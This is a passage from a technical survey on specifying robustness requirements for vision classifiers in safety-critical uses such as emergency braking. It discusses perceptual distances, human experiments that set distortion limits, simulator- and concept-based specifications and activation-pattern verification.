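The most ambitious approach is to train a network to measure similarity as people do. LPIPS, introduced in 2018, runs two pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal values. The comparison is tuned using people's judgements about which of two altered pictures is closer to an original. DreamSim, introduced in 2023, works in much the same way but combines several newer networks. Engineers can then replace the pixel ball with the set of all pictures within some LPIPS distance of x.

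*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) calls this a neural perceptual threat model. It concludes that the LPIPS ball closely approximates the set of changes that people don't notice, and that networks trained against attacks in this ball also resist kinds of attack that were absent from their training. This is an advantage over pixel norms because one requirement covers many kinds of change. But these are changes that people can't see, and a pedestrian classifier must also handle changes that people see and disregard, such as a different coat.

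We can even prove robustness in LPIPS distance, using a rule very similar to the one in Lemma 4. A nearest prototype classifier stores labelled prototypes and gives a new picture the label of the closest one. Suppose the nearest prototype with the chosen label is at distance 0.2 and the nearest with any other label is at 0.5. Moving the picture by r can increase the first distance by at most r and reduce the second by at most r, so the label can't change while r is below (0.5 − 0.2)/2 = 0.15. This calculation needs only the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two points is never more than the total distance when going through a third.

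*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) derives such certificates for several distances, including LPIPS. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, the LPIPS version labelled 80.3% of pictures correctly and had a certificate for 40.5%. A standard network trained against attacks labelled 71.6% correctly and withstood LPIPS attacks on 9.8%.

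The 80.3% accuracy also shows how far LPIPS is from being aligned. By Lemma 4, an aligned distance would get 100% with any one prototype per class, as long as people would give each prototype its label. Poorly chosen prototypes may account for some of the errors, but the choice wouldn't matter if LPIPS were aligned. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks get more than 99% right, so by this measure our classifiers are much better than our distances.

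Unlike a pixel norm, a learned distance is itself a neural network, so attackers can fool it too. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) fooled leading learned distances that, like DreamSim, combine several networks. If a tiny change can make the measured distance jump, the ball around x may leave out pictures that look identical to x. The ball may also include pictures of something else if an attacker can change the content while keeping the measured distance small.

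Ghazanfari and colleagues responded by training LipSim, a distance that provably can't change much when the pixels change little. The proof still uses a pixel norm to measure the change in pixels. Its guarantee of stability is useful, but it doesn't establish that the distance agrees with people. The evidence for that is still a finite set of human judgements, so engineers who put a learned distance into a specification are trusting a second trained network to match human perception.

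## Requirements measured in experiments on people

Tramèr and colleagues discovered that a radius of 0.4 was too large for handwritten digits only by showing people the altered pictures. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) start with such an experiment in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They measure how much frost, blur or noise they can add to a picture before people become worse at recognising objects in it, and then require the classifier to handle the same amount.

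### Choosing realistic changes

Hu and colleagues chose the changes with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision systems. Each entry names a place in the process (the light source, the air in between, the object, the camera or the algorithm), a property of that place, and a way that property can go wrong. Entry 1018, for example, concerns the camera's focus, and blurring a picture simulates the fault. They removed the entries about algorithms, about several cameras working together and about changes over time, which left 954.

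They then reviewed 50 image-altering functions from two public software collections. Of these, 45 matched an entry on the checklist, and 31 of the 45 could be varied smoothly from weak to strong. Keeping one function per entry left eight: frost, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, and changes to brightness, contrast, colour balance (RGB) and colour in general (colour jitter).

Each of these eight changes was included because of a named hazard, whereas an ℓ∞ ball includes any change within the norm bound. But the eight cover only a small part of the 954 entries, and nothing on the shortened list covers a flickering camera image.

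### Measuring visual change

The setting of an image transformation is a poor measure of how much it changes what people see. Brightening a photo of a dark street can make a pedestrian easier to see, but the same setting can wash out a photo of a bright street. Pixel norms don't measure this change well either, so Hu and colleagues use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a score designed to predict how good a distorted picture looks to people.

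VIF estimates what share of the information in the original a viewer could still extract from the altered picture. It breaks both pictures down into patterns of different sizes, treats the alteration of each pattern as fading plus added noise, and models the viewer's own visual system as a further source of noise. A score of 1 means that nothing has been lost, and 0 that everything has. The visual change from x to x′ is then

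Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′).

Hu and colleagues set Δv to 0 if VIF is above 1, which indicates an improvement, or if the change is invisible according to a second score. Their poster about the method shows a photograph with three amounts of artificial frost. The frost is barely visible at Δv = 0.005, heavy but tolerable at 0.71, and so heavy at 0.96 that people can't recognise the object.

### Two requirements

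The first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that the classifier must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals, as long as the visual change stays within a limit t_c. If X is a random original with label Y and X′ is its altered version, then

P(f(X′) = Y | Δv(X, X′) ≤ t_c) ≥ P(f(X) = Y).

The second, prediction-preservation, compares the classifier with itself and needs no labels:

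P(f(X′) = f(X) | Δv(X, X′) ≤ t_p) ≥ P(f(X′) = f(X) | Δv(X, X′) ≤ ε).

The limits t_c and t_p are the largest visual changes that don't measurably worsen people's recognition. The value ε is a very small visual change, for instance one that only 5% of the altered pictures fall below. The classifier must keep its labels as often across the whole range of changes up to t_p as it does for changes up to ε.

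Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three photographs of cars, each brightened once mildly and once strongly. ResNet50 recognises a car in one of the three originals and in two of the six brightened versions. Its accuracy is one third on both sets, so it meets the first requirement. It violates the second because it keeps its label on all three mildly brightened pictures but on only five of the six overall.

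A classifier that is right a third of the time can therefore pass. A classifier that always answers "no car" can also pass if the mix of pictures stays the same, because its accuracy never falls and its answer never changes. The requirements are partial specifications that limit how much a classifier's performance may drop, so engineers have to combine them with a limit on the disagreement rate for unaltered pictures. A classifier may also go from passing to failing because it improves on clear pictures but stays the same on frosty ones.

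Hu and colleagues call the requirements "machine-verifiable", meaning that a program can test them on a sample. Both sides of each formula are averages over a distribution of pictures, so even a clear pass would not prove anything about any particular frosty picture.

### How much people tolerated

To find t_c and t_p, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and answered "car" or "not car". For each of the eight changes, the researchers made 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures covering the full range of Δv. Five people judged each altered picture and each original, which gave 80,000 answers. A smaller experiment applied four of the changes to pictures from CIFAR-10, which are much less sharp.

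They sorted the altered pictures into intervals by Δv, smoothed the results, and looked for the first interval in which people did significantly worse, according to a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level. For t_c, "worse" means less accurate than on the originals. For t_p, it means less consistent than under minimal changes. (The written formula stops where a probability rises to 0.05, but a p-value normally signals a drop by falling below 0.05, so the verbal description is the better guide.)

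No participant saw two versions of the same picture, so the measure of human consistency compares one person's answer on the original with another person's answer on the altered version. Some of the measured inconsistency is therefore ordinary disagreement between people. Using minimally changed pictures as a baseline is a sensible way to allow for this.

These are the limits they found:

| Change | ImageNet t_c | ImageNet t_p | CIFAR-10 t_c | CIFAR-10 t_p |
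|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour balance (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

For most of the image changes tested, people recognised cars as well as before even after the image had lost more than three quarters of its visual information, as measured by the VIF score. Certificates for tiny pixel changes do not cover changes nearly this large.

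On ImageNet, people's answers start to change at a contrast limit of 0.28, but their accuracy doesn't drop until 0.77. This is odd because, with only two possible answers, accuracy can hold steady while answers change only if corrections cancel out new mistakes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops before answers start to change. The 0.28 may be a chance result.

### Thirteen classifiers and no pass

To check a classifier, Hu and colleagues draw 200 batches of 50 pictures, alter each picture by a random amount within the human-tolerated range, and compare the accuracy before and after. The average loss is the reliability distance, Δm. They accept the classifier at 95% confidence only if

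Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0,

where σ is a standard deviation computed from the batches. For ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, so Δm = 0.0045, and σ was 0.0061. The sum is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145, which is above zero, so ResNet50 fails. It also fails prediction-preservation, with 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085.

None of the 13 classifiers tested met the requirements at 95% confidence. The ImageNet classifiers came close, losing between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the CIFAR-10 classifiers lost between 0.8 and 8 points.

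"None passed" sounds worse than it is, because the test is almost impossible to pass. Suppose a classifier is as accurate as ResNet50 on the originals and labels every noisy picture correctly. Its distance is then −0.0047, the best it could possibly be. But in batches of 50, its accuracy on the originals alone would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.0097, and −0.0047 + 1.645 × 0.0097 ≈ 0.011. So this classifier fails too. (The published σ of 0.0061 is smaller than batches of 50 should produce. With batches large enough to explain it, roughly 370 pictures each, the classifier would still narrowly fail.)

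σ measures how much single batches differ, so drawing more batches doesn't make it smaller. The uncertainty about the average of 200 batches is about 14 times smaller than σ. If the test used that smaller value instead, ResNet50 would still fail because its measured loss is above zero, but passing would become possible.

Even a correct test would be strict, because the requirement allows no loss. A classifier with no real loss has a measured loss above zero about half the time, and would pass a 95% test only about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually handle this by fixing a small acceptable loss in advance. With an allowance of two percentage points, ResNet50 would pass the noise check even with the inflated σ, because 0.0145 is below 0.02. Whoever set the allowance would have to justify it, but could do so openly, based on how the loss would affect the car.

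Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their standard may seem too hard, but they kept it to make the comparison between people and machines fair. They suggest that training on pictures from the human-tolerated range might enable classifiers to meet it. They also take it as a sign that the requirement can be satisfied that several ImageNet classifiers had slightly negative distances for prediction-preservation. That evidence is weak. One classifier kept 99.0% of its labels under minimal frost and 99.27% over the whole range. If the first number comes from the mildest 5% of 10,000 pictures, it reflects about five changed labels out of 500, and one or two fewer changed labels would close the gap.

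The comparison with existing benchmarks has a similar weakness. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, two standard sets of altered pictures, use five fixed settings per change. Hu and colleagues soundly criticize these settings by showing that they do not cover the full range of changes that people tolerate. But the figures in their main example of a hidden fault conflict. The example is RLAT, a CIFAR-10 classifier, under JPEG compression. RLAT ranked first on the benchmark, fifth on correctness-preservation and first on prediction-preservation. Its accuracy reportedly fell by 4.8 points, so at least 4.8% of its labels must have changed, yet it reportedly kept 97.7% of them over the same range, which means that only 2.3% changed. Either at least one of these numbers is wrong or the two samples differed.

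### When a drop becomes detectable

The limits depend on how many people took part. If people are right on 95% of the original pictures, the binomial test with 100 answers in an interval detects a drop only if accuracy falls to 90% or lower. With 1,000 answers, it detects a fall to a little under 94%, and with 10,000, a fall to 94.6%.

If recognition gets gradually worse as the frost thickens, a larger experiment will detect the drop at lighter frost and set a lower limit. Perversely, careless research therefore produces the stricter requirement. With very few participants, the test might find no drop at all, and the classifier would have to recognise cars in pictures that nobody can make out. The test would detect even a trivial drop if there were millions of participants, and the limit could shrink towards zero.

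Hu and colleagues collected 5,000 answers on altered pictures for each ImageNet change, an average of only 125 per interval if there are 40 intervals. Five people judged each altered picture. If a car is hard to see, all five may miss it, so their answers contain less information than the binomial test assumes.

Fixing an allowance in advance would help here too. Engineers could define the limit as the largest Δv up to which people's accuracy is, with 95% confidence, no more than two percentage points below their accuracy on the originals. A small experiment would then give a cautious, low limit, and more data would raise it towards the true value, making the requirement on the classifier stricter, as it should.

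To show that the limits are stable, Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the pictures, and found that the curves agreed with the curve for the full data. But each subset is part of the data it was compared with, so the curves were bound to look similar. Repeating the experiment with new people and new pictures would be a much better test.

### Changes that VIF cannot measure

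The limits range from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. If Δv measured how hard a picture is to recognise, people would fail at about the same value for every kind of change. VIF can therefore be used to compare amounts of one kind of change, but engineers can't use a limit for blur to set one for colour. This is unsurprising because researchers validated VIF against opinions about picture quality, and people can easily recognise a car in a poor picture.

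VIF also applies only to changes that amount to local fading and noise. It doesn't cover changes in a car's position, tilt or distance from the camera, which occur constantly in driving. Later papers that build on the method acknowledge that it needs a different score for geometric changes.

*Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) reports that people looking at natural pictures begin to notice a rotation at about 3.6 degrees, a change of size at about 3%, and a sideways shift at about 0.23 degrees of the visual field. The classical threshold for a shift in artificial patterns is about a tenth of that, at 0.024 degrees. People can still recognise a car rotated far more than 3.6 degrees, so requiring a classifier to tolerate only changes too small to notice would be valid but very weak.

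A pedestrian half hidden behind a van is even harder to handle, because no single number describes a person's visibility in a way that matters for recognition. Covering the head can have a very different effect from covering the feet.

### Glances, cameras and datasets

Participants had 200 milliseconds per picture, whereas a driver can look again at anything unclear. Hu and colleagues defend the time limit because it makes the comparison between people and machines fair, which is a good reason when the aim is to compare two visual systems. That fairness is irrelevant to an emergency brake, and a requirement based on a glance is probably too lenient for one, because people who could look for longer would probably tolerate more frost.

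MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* describes experiments in which researchers showed people pictures more than 200,000 times. They found that existing test sets contain mostly pictures that people recognise quickly. Larger networks had improved a lot on these pictures, but much less on those that people take longer to recognise.

The limits also don't carry over from one collection of pictures to another. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 on ImageNet but only up to 0.61 on CIFAR-10, and JPEG compression up to 0.94 on ImageNet but only up to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. This makes sense, since CIFAR-10 pictures already look blurry. Hu and colleagues say that the data are specific to one task, one distribution of pictures and one set of changes. They expect that engineers can reuse the data for similar pictures, such as road scenes from the same area taken by cameras of the same quality.

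A car maker that buys a sharper camera, or starts selling cars in another country, would therefore need a new experiment. Hu and colleagues argue that this takes little time. For each change, people look at 5,000 altered pictures for 0.2 seconds each, or 1,000 seconds in all, whereas labelling a training set of 100,000 pictures might take 600,000 seconds. The 1,000 seconds leave out the time people need to answer and the work of screening them, but the experiment would still be practical if it took ten times as long.

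The test draws the settings of each function uniformly, and Hu and colleagues concede that this may not fit every use, because heavy snow matters little for cars in the tropics. The average can also hide failures near the limit. If only 2% of the test pictures have frost between 0.80 and 0.84, a classifier that fails on half of them loses one percentage point overall. Checking each interval separately would reveal these failures, but it would require more test pictures.

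### Comparing whole curves

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compares people and networks over the full range of visual change. The researchers tested 14 changes, including several kinds of blur and noise, on 7,718 people. Participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds but now chose from 16 categories. They gave about 70,000 answers on altered pictures and 50,000 on originals.

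For each change, the researchers draw one curve for people, h(v), and one for the network, m(v). Each shows the share of correct answers at visual change v, from 0 to 1. (A second pair of curves shows how often the answer stays the same as on the original.) The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index measures how much of the human performance the network reproduces:

HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫ h(v) dv.

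The Model Robustness Superiority Index measures how far the network exceeds people:

MRSI = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv / ∫ m(v) dv.

For example, suppose people are 90% accurate up to v = 0.8 and 50% accurate beyond it, while the network is 80% accurate up to v = 0.8 and 60% accurate beyond it. The area under the human curve is 0.82 and the area under the network's is 0.76. People lead by an area of 0.08 up to v = 0.8, so HMRI = 1 − 0.08/0.82 ≈ 0.90. The network leads by 0.02 beyond it, so MRSI = 0.02/0.76 ≈ 0.03. With two separate scores, the network's lead on nearly unrecognisable pictures can't offset its mistakes on clear ones.

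This approach avoids the arbitrary significance test, because the curves don't depend systematically on the number of participants. But an HMRI of 0.90 is a measurement, and engineers still have to decide what value to require. The index also gives equal weight to every part of v's range, including the last, where many pictures have no human label and the ideal requirement would allow any answer.

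Shen and colleagues tested 21 networks. Under Gaussian noise, none reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The three closest were DINOv2 (a large network trained without labels), DeiT-B (a vision transformer), and a ConvNeXt network trained against attacks. All three kept their labels at least as consistently as people over the whole range and were more accurate than people once v passed about 0.85. The gap between networks and people was largest for blur.

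Exact values are available for two older networks, before and after brief retraining on about 12,000 pictures:

| Network | Change | HMRI for accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Median blur | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Frost | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Glass blur | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| SIN (trained on pictures with altered textures) | Median blur | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| SIN | Frost | 0.51 | 0.63 |
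| SIN | Glass blur | 0.41 | 0.69 |

For median blur, ResNet-50 averaged 53% accuracy over the whole range, while the index implies about 84% for people. Retraining partly confirmed the earlier hope that suitable training pictures would help, but the networks still fell well short of people.

Such gains may be narrow. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), from which these experiments take their design, found that networks trained on a particular distortion outperformed people on exactly that distortion. A developer who knows that the test consists of frost and blur can train the classifier on both, and passing is then little evidence that it can handle rain on the lens.

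Shen and colleagues found that people's performance curves were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and also across five kinds of blur. They suggest measuring people once for each group of similar changes and reusing the result. Their test of whether two changes look alike takes about five minutes instead of more than five hours. The networks, however, coped better with heavy uniform noise than with heavy Gaussian noise. So engineers may be able to reuse human data within a group, but they have to test the classifier on every kind of change in it.

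Newer networks have narrowed the gap further. On the distorted pictures of *LAION-C*, the best models matched or slightly surpassed people, and models were typically more accurate than people when the distortion hid parts of the picture or changed its brightness. These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, who used other networks and distortions and required a match at every level of change. The *LAION-C* results suggest that the best current classifiers could meet a requirement based on human glances if the requirement allowed a small loss. Researchers are still refining the human scale. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) proposes a human-centred spectrum of unfamiliar pictures to map where human and machine errors align.

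### From labels to boxes

*DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. It splits the task into locating objects and naming those located. For example, a car's camera has to find a pedestrian before it can classify one.

The standard scores split in the same way. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are right. Suppose a detector labels 100 boxes "person". A box counts as well placed if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. If 80 boxes are well placed and 60 of those contain a person, then

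precision = 80/100 × 60/80 = 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60.

*Metric Decomposition*, a supplement to the paper, splits recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds) in a similar way. It therefore also splits average precision, which combines precision and recall.

The central theorem is that a detector that meets the requirement for each subtask also meets the requirement for the whole task. *Reliability Requirements*, another supplement, proves this from the fact that if neither factor falls when the picture changes, their product can't fall either. The limit for the whole task is the smallest of the subtask limits. Each requirement concerns an average over a range, so a detector that passes up to 0.9 may not pass up to 0.8. Each subtask requirement must therefore also include the smaller limits.

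The converse of the theorem is false, because a detector can meet the requirement for the whole task and still fail one for a subtask. If frost lowers the first factor from 0.80 to 0.75 and raises the second from 0.75 to 0.80, precision stays at 0.60, but the detector now fails the requirement for locating objects. The theorem also concerns true values, which engineers can only estimate. The combined conclusion is still no less reliable than the separate checks, because a detector that violates the whole-task requirement must violate at least one subtask requirement. If each check wrongly passes a detector at most 5% of the time, a detector that violates the whole-task requirement passes both checks at most 5% of the time.

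Scoring locating and naming separately can distinguish detectors that have the same average precision. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 for people. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met each requirement, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for naming, and the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The first would probably be the better choice for the emergency braking system SMIRK, because its radar already indicates where to look.

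Researchers can also have people locate objects in one task and name an object in a given box in another, then reuse both results for more complex tasks. According to *DecompoVision*, this can cut the time for experiments by a third. So far, *Human Experiment* lists results for only two image changes, frost and brightness.

Setting a human limit is more complicated for detectors because the number of objects a detector reports depends on its confidence threshold, and each threshold gives a different pair of precision and recall. The researchers test people's precision and recall separately and take the smaller limit. They do this only at thresholds with enough human data, and use the limit from the threshold with the most data for the others. An emergency brake runs at one threshold, chosen to balance missed pedestrians against false alarms, so engineers would need to measure people's tolerance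 at that threshold.

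## Specifications built from simulators and learned concepts

Engineers can use experiments on frost and blur to determine how much change a classifier must tolerate, but people still have to label the original pictures because of the grounding problem. Several groups have tried to get the missing vocabulary from a simulator, a second network, a model trained on captions, or the classifier's own internal values.

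### Stating the requirement over scenes

A driving simulator starts from a description of a scene and turns it into a picture. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose writing the requirement in terms of the description. Let s be the list of parameters that describe a scene, S the set of all permitted lists, and g the renderer that turns s into an image. A requirement on a network f then has the form

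for every s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))) holds.

For the emergency brake, s might contain the weather, the height of the sun, and the position, posture and clothing of every person. Let near(s) mean that scene s has a fully visible pedestrian within 50 metres, and none(s) that it has no pedestrian at all. One possible requirement is:

for every s in S, if near(s), then f(g(s)) = "pedestrian", and if none(s), then f(g(s)) = "no pedestrian".

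A program can evaluate both conditions from s, without using the picture. A classifier that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", violates this requirement.

A proof would cover every image the simulator can produce, including images nobody has rendered. It carries over to real roads only under two assumptions that Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge: the images are realistic, and the scenes cover the situations the car will meet. The first can fail in thick simulated fog, where s contains a pedestrian whom people can't see in the image. The second fails if the simulator has no model of a wheelchair, because then no s describes a wheelchair user.

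A renderer also lets engineers improve on local robustness. Seshia and colleagues list semantic invariance as a kind of property that engineers might specify for a network. With a renderer, engineers can require f(g(s)) = f(g(s′)) whenever s and s′ differ only in the colour of a coat. Changing the colour can alter hundreds of pixels by large amounts, which puts the new image far outside any ball that a tool can verify, but engineers know in advance that the human label stays the same.

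Girard-Satabin and colleagues would also like a separate perception network p that recovers the scene from the image to within a tolerance:

for every s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

A specification can require accurate estimates of a scene from its image even if different scenes sometimes produce the same image, but only if those scenes are nearly the same. When a van hides a pedestrian, the image may be identical whether the pedestrian is 10 or 30 metres away, so any estimate of the distance is wrong by at least 10 metres in one of the two scenes. The specification therefore has to leave out whatever the camera can't see.

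*CAMUS* uses a tiny example in which images consist of black and white pixels, a white pixel is an obstacle, and the network must give a warning if one appears in the bottom half. As the paper concedes, an obstacle has an exact definition here, so the example avoids the difficulty that the simulator is supposed to solve. The abstract announces a proof, but the paper reports no results. For a realistic simulator, engineers would have to translate the renderer itself into logic, which the paper leaves for later.

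### A small network in place of the simulator

One way to avoid this translation is to train a small network to imitate the simulator's pictures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. The imitating network has only about 29,000 weights. It takes the car's state and a few numbers for conditions such as lighting, and produces a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. Twenty times a second, another network estimates the distance to the obstacle from the image and a third sets the brakes.

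They divide all starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the tool tries to prove that the car stops in time under all permitted conditions. They also applied their method to an older renderer for grey images:

| Renderer | Proved safe | Counterexample | Unresolved | Similarity to the simulator's images (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
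| Older, grey | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 0.449 |
| New, colour | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 0.823 |

Counterexamples appear in about 35% of cells, but many are unavoidable because in about 32% of the grid no controller could stop the car in time. Under full braking, the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v.

The similarity scores are a bigger problem, because the only complete result is for the renderer whose images look least like the simulator's. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their renderer to a camera. They also trained it on simulated images, so the proof is about a renderer that imitates a simulator, which itself imitates a real road.

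One advantage of their renderer is that its inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can tell which conditions a proof covers. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the internal variables of a trained image model to check requirements such as turning right when the image indicates a right turn. Such a proof is informative only to the extent that those variables have a clear meaning.

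Verifiability also trades off against accuracy. In about ten hours on one graphics processor, the tool proved 120 cells safe for a simple distance estimator with an average error of 0.38 metres, but only 10 for a larger one with an error of 0.17 metres.

### A second network as the condition

Real camera images come without a scene description. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to. They wanted to prove that its output never steers the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. People can label images of right bends, and a small network h can learn from these labels.

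This h reads the values in one of the Audi network's last layers instead of the image, so the tool only has to analyse the few layers after that one. The proof shows that no values within certain ranges make h indicate a right bend while the Audi network steers far left. It assumes that the values stay within the ranges seen in training, which the car can monitor as it drives. It also assumes that if h labelled all its training images correctly, it will label every other image correctly too. Cheng and colleagues call this second assumption "perfect generalization", and it is hardly realistic.

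Under these assumptions, they proved the property about steering far left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight on a right bend, and they suspect a flaw in the network itself. For another feature, traffic in adjacent lanes, h was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. They attribute this to the last layers of a steering network discarding information that doesn't affect the steering.

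If h can make mistakes, Cheng and colleagues replace the assumption of perfection with a probability. Let γ be the probability that an image shows the feature and h misses it. The proof leaves these images out, so they claim the guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that no training image h misses causes a violation. This number is misleading for rare features. If 1% of images show a pedestrian and h never reports one, γ is 1%, so the guarantee has a probability of 99% even though it covers no pedestrians. The share of pedestrian images that h misses, 100% in this case, would be a much better measure.

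In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider keep the two networks apart. Their specification network h sees the image itself, and the requirement on a driving network f is

for every image x, if h(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "slow down".

The tool translates both networks into one set of constraints and searches for an image that violates the requirement. This required extending an existing tool to accept two networks at once, which VNN-LIB 2.0 now supports.

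Their experiments test a simpler property, that f outputs a class whenever h recognises it. On traffic signs shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, the tool proved the property every time. On handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every problem except one, on which it ran out of time. They attribute the proofs to the low resolution. But the property would also hold for any f if the specification network h never recognised the class, and the published results don't rule this out. Such a network would still be fairly accurate, since most pictures don't show the sign in question. Engineers should therefore check that h recognises some new examples.

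When a property covers all possible inputs, its counterexamples often look like noise. To avoid this, Xie, Kersting and Neider add an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images more accurately when they are similar to its training data, so they restrict the property to images with a small reconstruction error. The resulting counterexamples look much more like digits. This defines "realistic image" exactly, but the definition depends on another trained network.

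### Concepts from captions

Training a new network for every concept takes a lot of labelling. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) instead takes its concepts from CLIP, a model already trained on captioned pictures. CLIP converts each picture and each caption into a vector of 512 numbers, and the vectors for a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To measure how metallic a picture is, a program averages the vectors for captions like "a photo of a metallic object" and computes the cosine of the angle between this average and the picture's vector.

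Their specification language, Con_spec, can state which label a classifier predicts and which of two concepts is stronger in a picture. For a classifier of cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, they give these examples:

- If a picture contains metal and wheels but no ears, the label is "truck" or "car".
- If the label is "truck", then wheels > ears, meaning that wheels are more strongly present than ears.

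The rule about wheels and ears tests whether the classifier predicts "truck" for the right reasons, but a classifier that never predicts "truck" satisfies it. Such rules can also be wrong. A classifier could violate the rule "if the label is 'pedestrian', then legs > wheels" by correctly recognising a person in a wheelchair.

Mangal and colleagues tried the language on 26,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, annotated for 18 attributes. They derived 522 comparisons like wheels > ears from the annotations, 72 of them for trucks. On test pictures of trucks, CLIP's measurements agreed with most of the comparisons, except those involving text.

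They then checked a different classifier, ResNet18, which labels 96.7% of the test pictures correctly. To avoid analysing CLIP's large image network, they fitted a linear map from ResNet18's internal values to CLIP's. The tool needs only this map and ResNet18's last layer, and each check takes a few seconds at most.

The tool searched boxes of internal values quickly, but the properties held only in small boxes. In three boxes it found no violation of any comparison, but each of these contained the values of only one picture, so the proof amounted to a test on that picture. Even a proof for a large box would assume that CLIP's representation of wheels matches people's concept of them and that the linear map preserves that representation. Mangal and colleagues checked the first assumption statistically and accept that their proofs are sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation.

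### Patterns inside the classifier

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) begin *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* by criticising local robustness, where researchers verify small balls around labelled images. Geng and colleagues call this "data as specification". They found that even the two most similar MNIST images of the same digit are much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. The balls around the training images therefore cover none of the test images.

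They propose using the network's internal units instead. Each unit computes max(0, z), so it is either on (positive) or off (zero). To find a pattern for the digit 1, a program feeds all the training images of 1s to the network and counts how often each unit is on. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern requires a unit to be on if it was on for at least 99% of these images, and off if it was on for at most 1%. It ignores the other units. A lower threshold adds units to the pattern, so fewer images follow it:

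| Threshold | Test images of 1s that follow the pattern (out of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

At the 99% threshold, a verification tool proved that the network labels every possible input that follows the pattern as a "1". The pattern covers 84% of the 1s in the test set. The abstract gives 84% for MNIST, but across all ten digits, about 78% of test images follow their digit's pattern. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1.

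The network's pattern of internal values for the digit 1 defines what that network treats as a typical 1, so a proof based on the pattern is about the network's label, not the human one. Suppose the network ignores a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 for human readers. The altered image produces almost the same internal values, so it can still match the pattern for 1, and the proof would then guarantee the wrong label. Retraining the network also changes the pattern, so engineers can't hold two versions of the network to the same definition.

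For a single image, the proof adds little, because running the network already shows which label it assigns. The patterns may be more useful as evidence that the label is correct. Of the 7,839 test images that followed some digit's pattern, 7,815 (99.7%) had that digit as their correct label. This statistical result doesn't depend on the proof.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the patterns cover more images by removing units that the proof doesn't need. Their program drops one unit at a time and reruns the verification tool, restoring the unit if the proof fails. For the digit 0, this took 751 runs, reduced the pattern from 751 units to 480, and raised the share of test 0s that follow it from 71.5% to 98.8%. Dropping random groups of units took only 33 runs and reached 93.0%. The exact figures need some caution because the original pattern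 for 1 covers 70% of test 1s in this paper and 84% in the earlier one, at the same threshold.

A larger region can also contain more images that people would label differently, and the method doesn't check for them. The tool can't yet verify the patterns for VGG-19, a large network for photographs, so the evidence there is empirical. The estimated patterns cover a significant share of unseen test pictures, and none of the adversarial examples that the researchers generated followed the pattern of the original label. A method that highlights the parts of a picture behind a label also gave nearly the same result when the researchers ignored the units outside the pattern.

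### Who specifies the second network?

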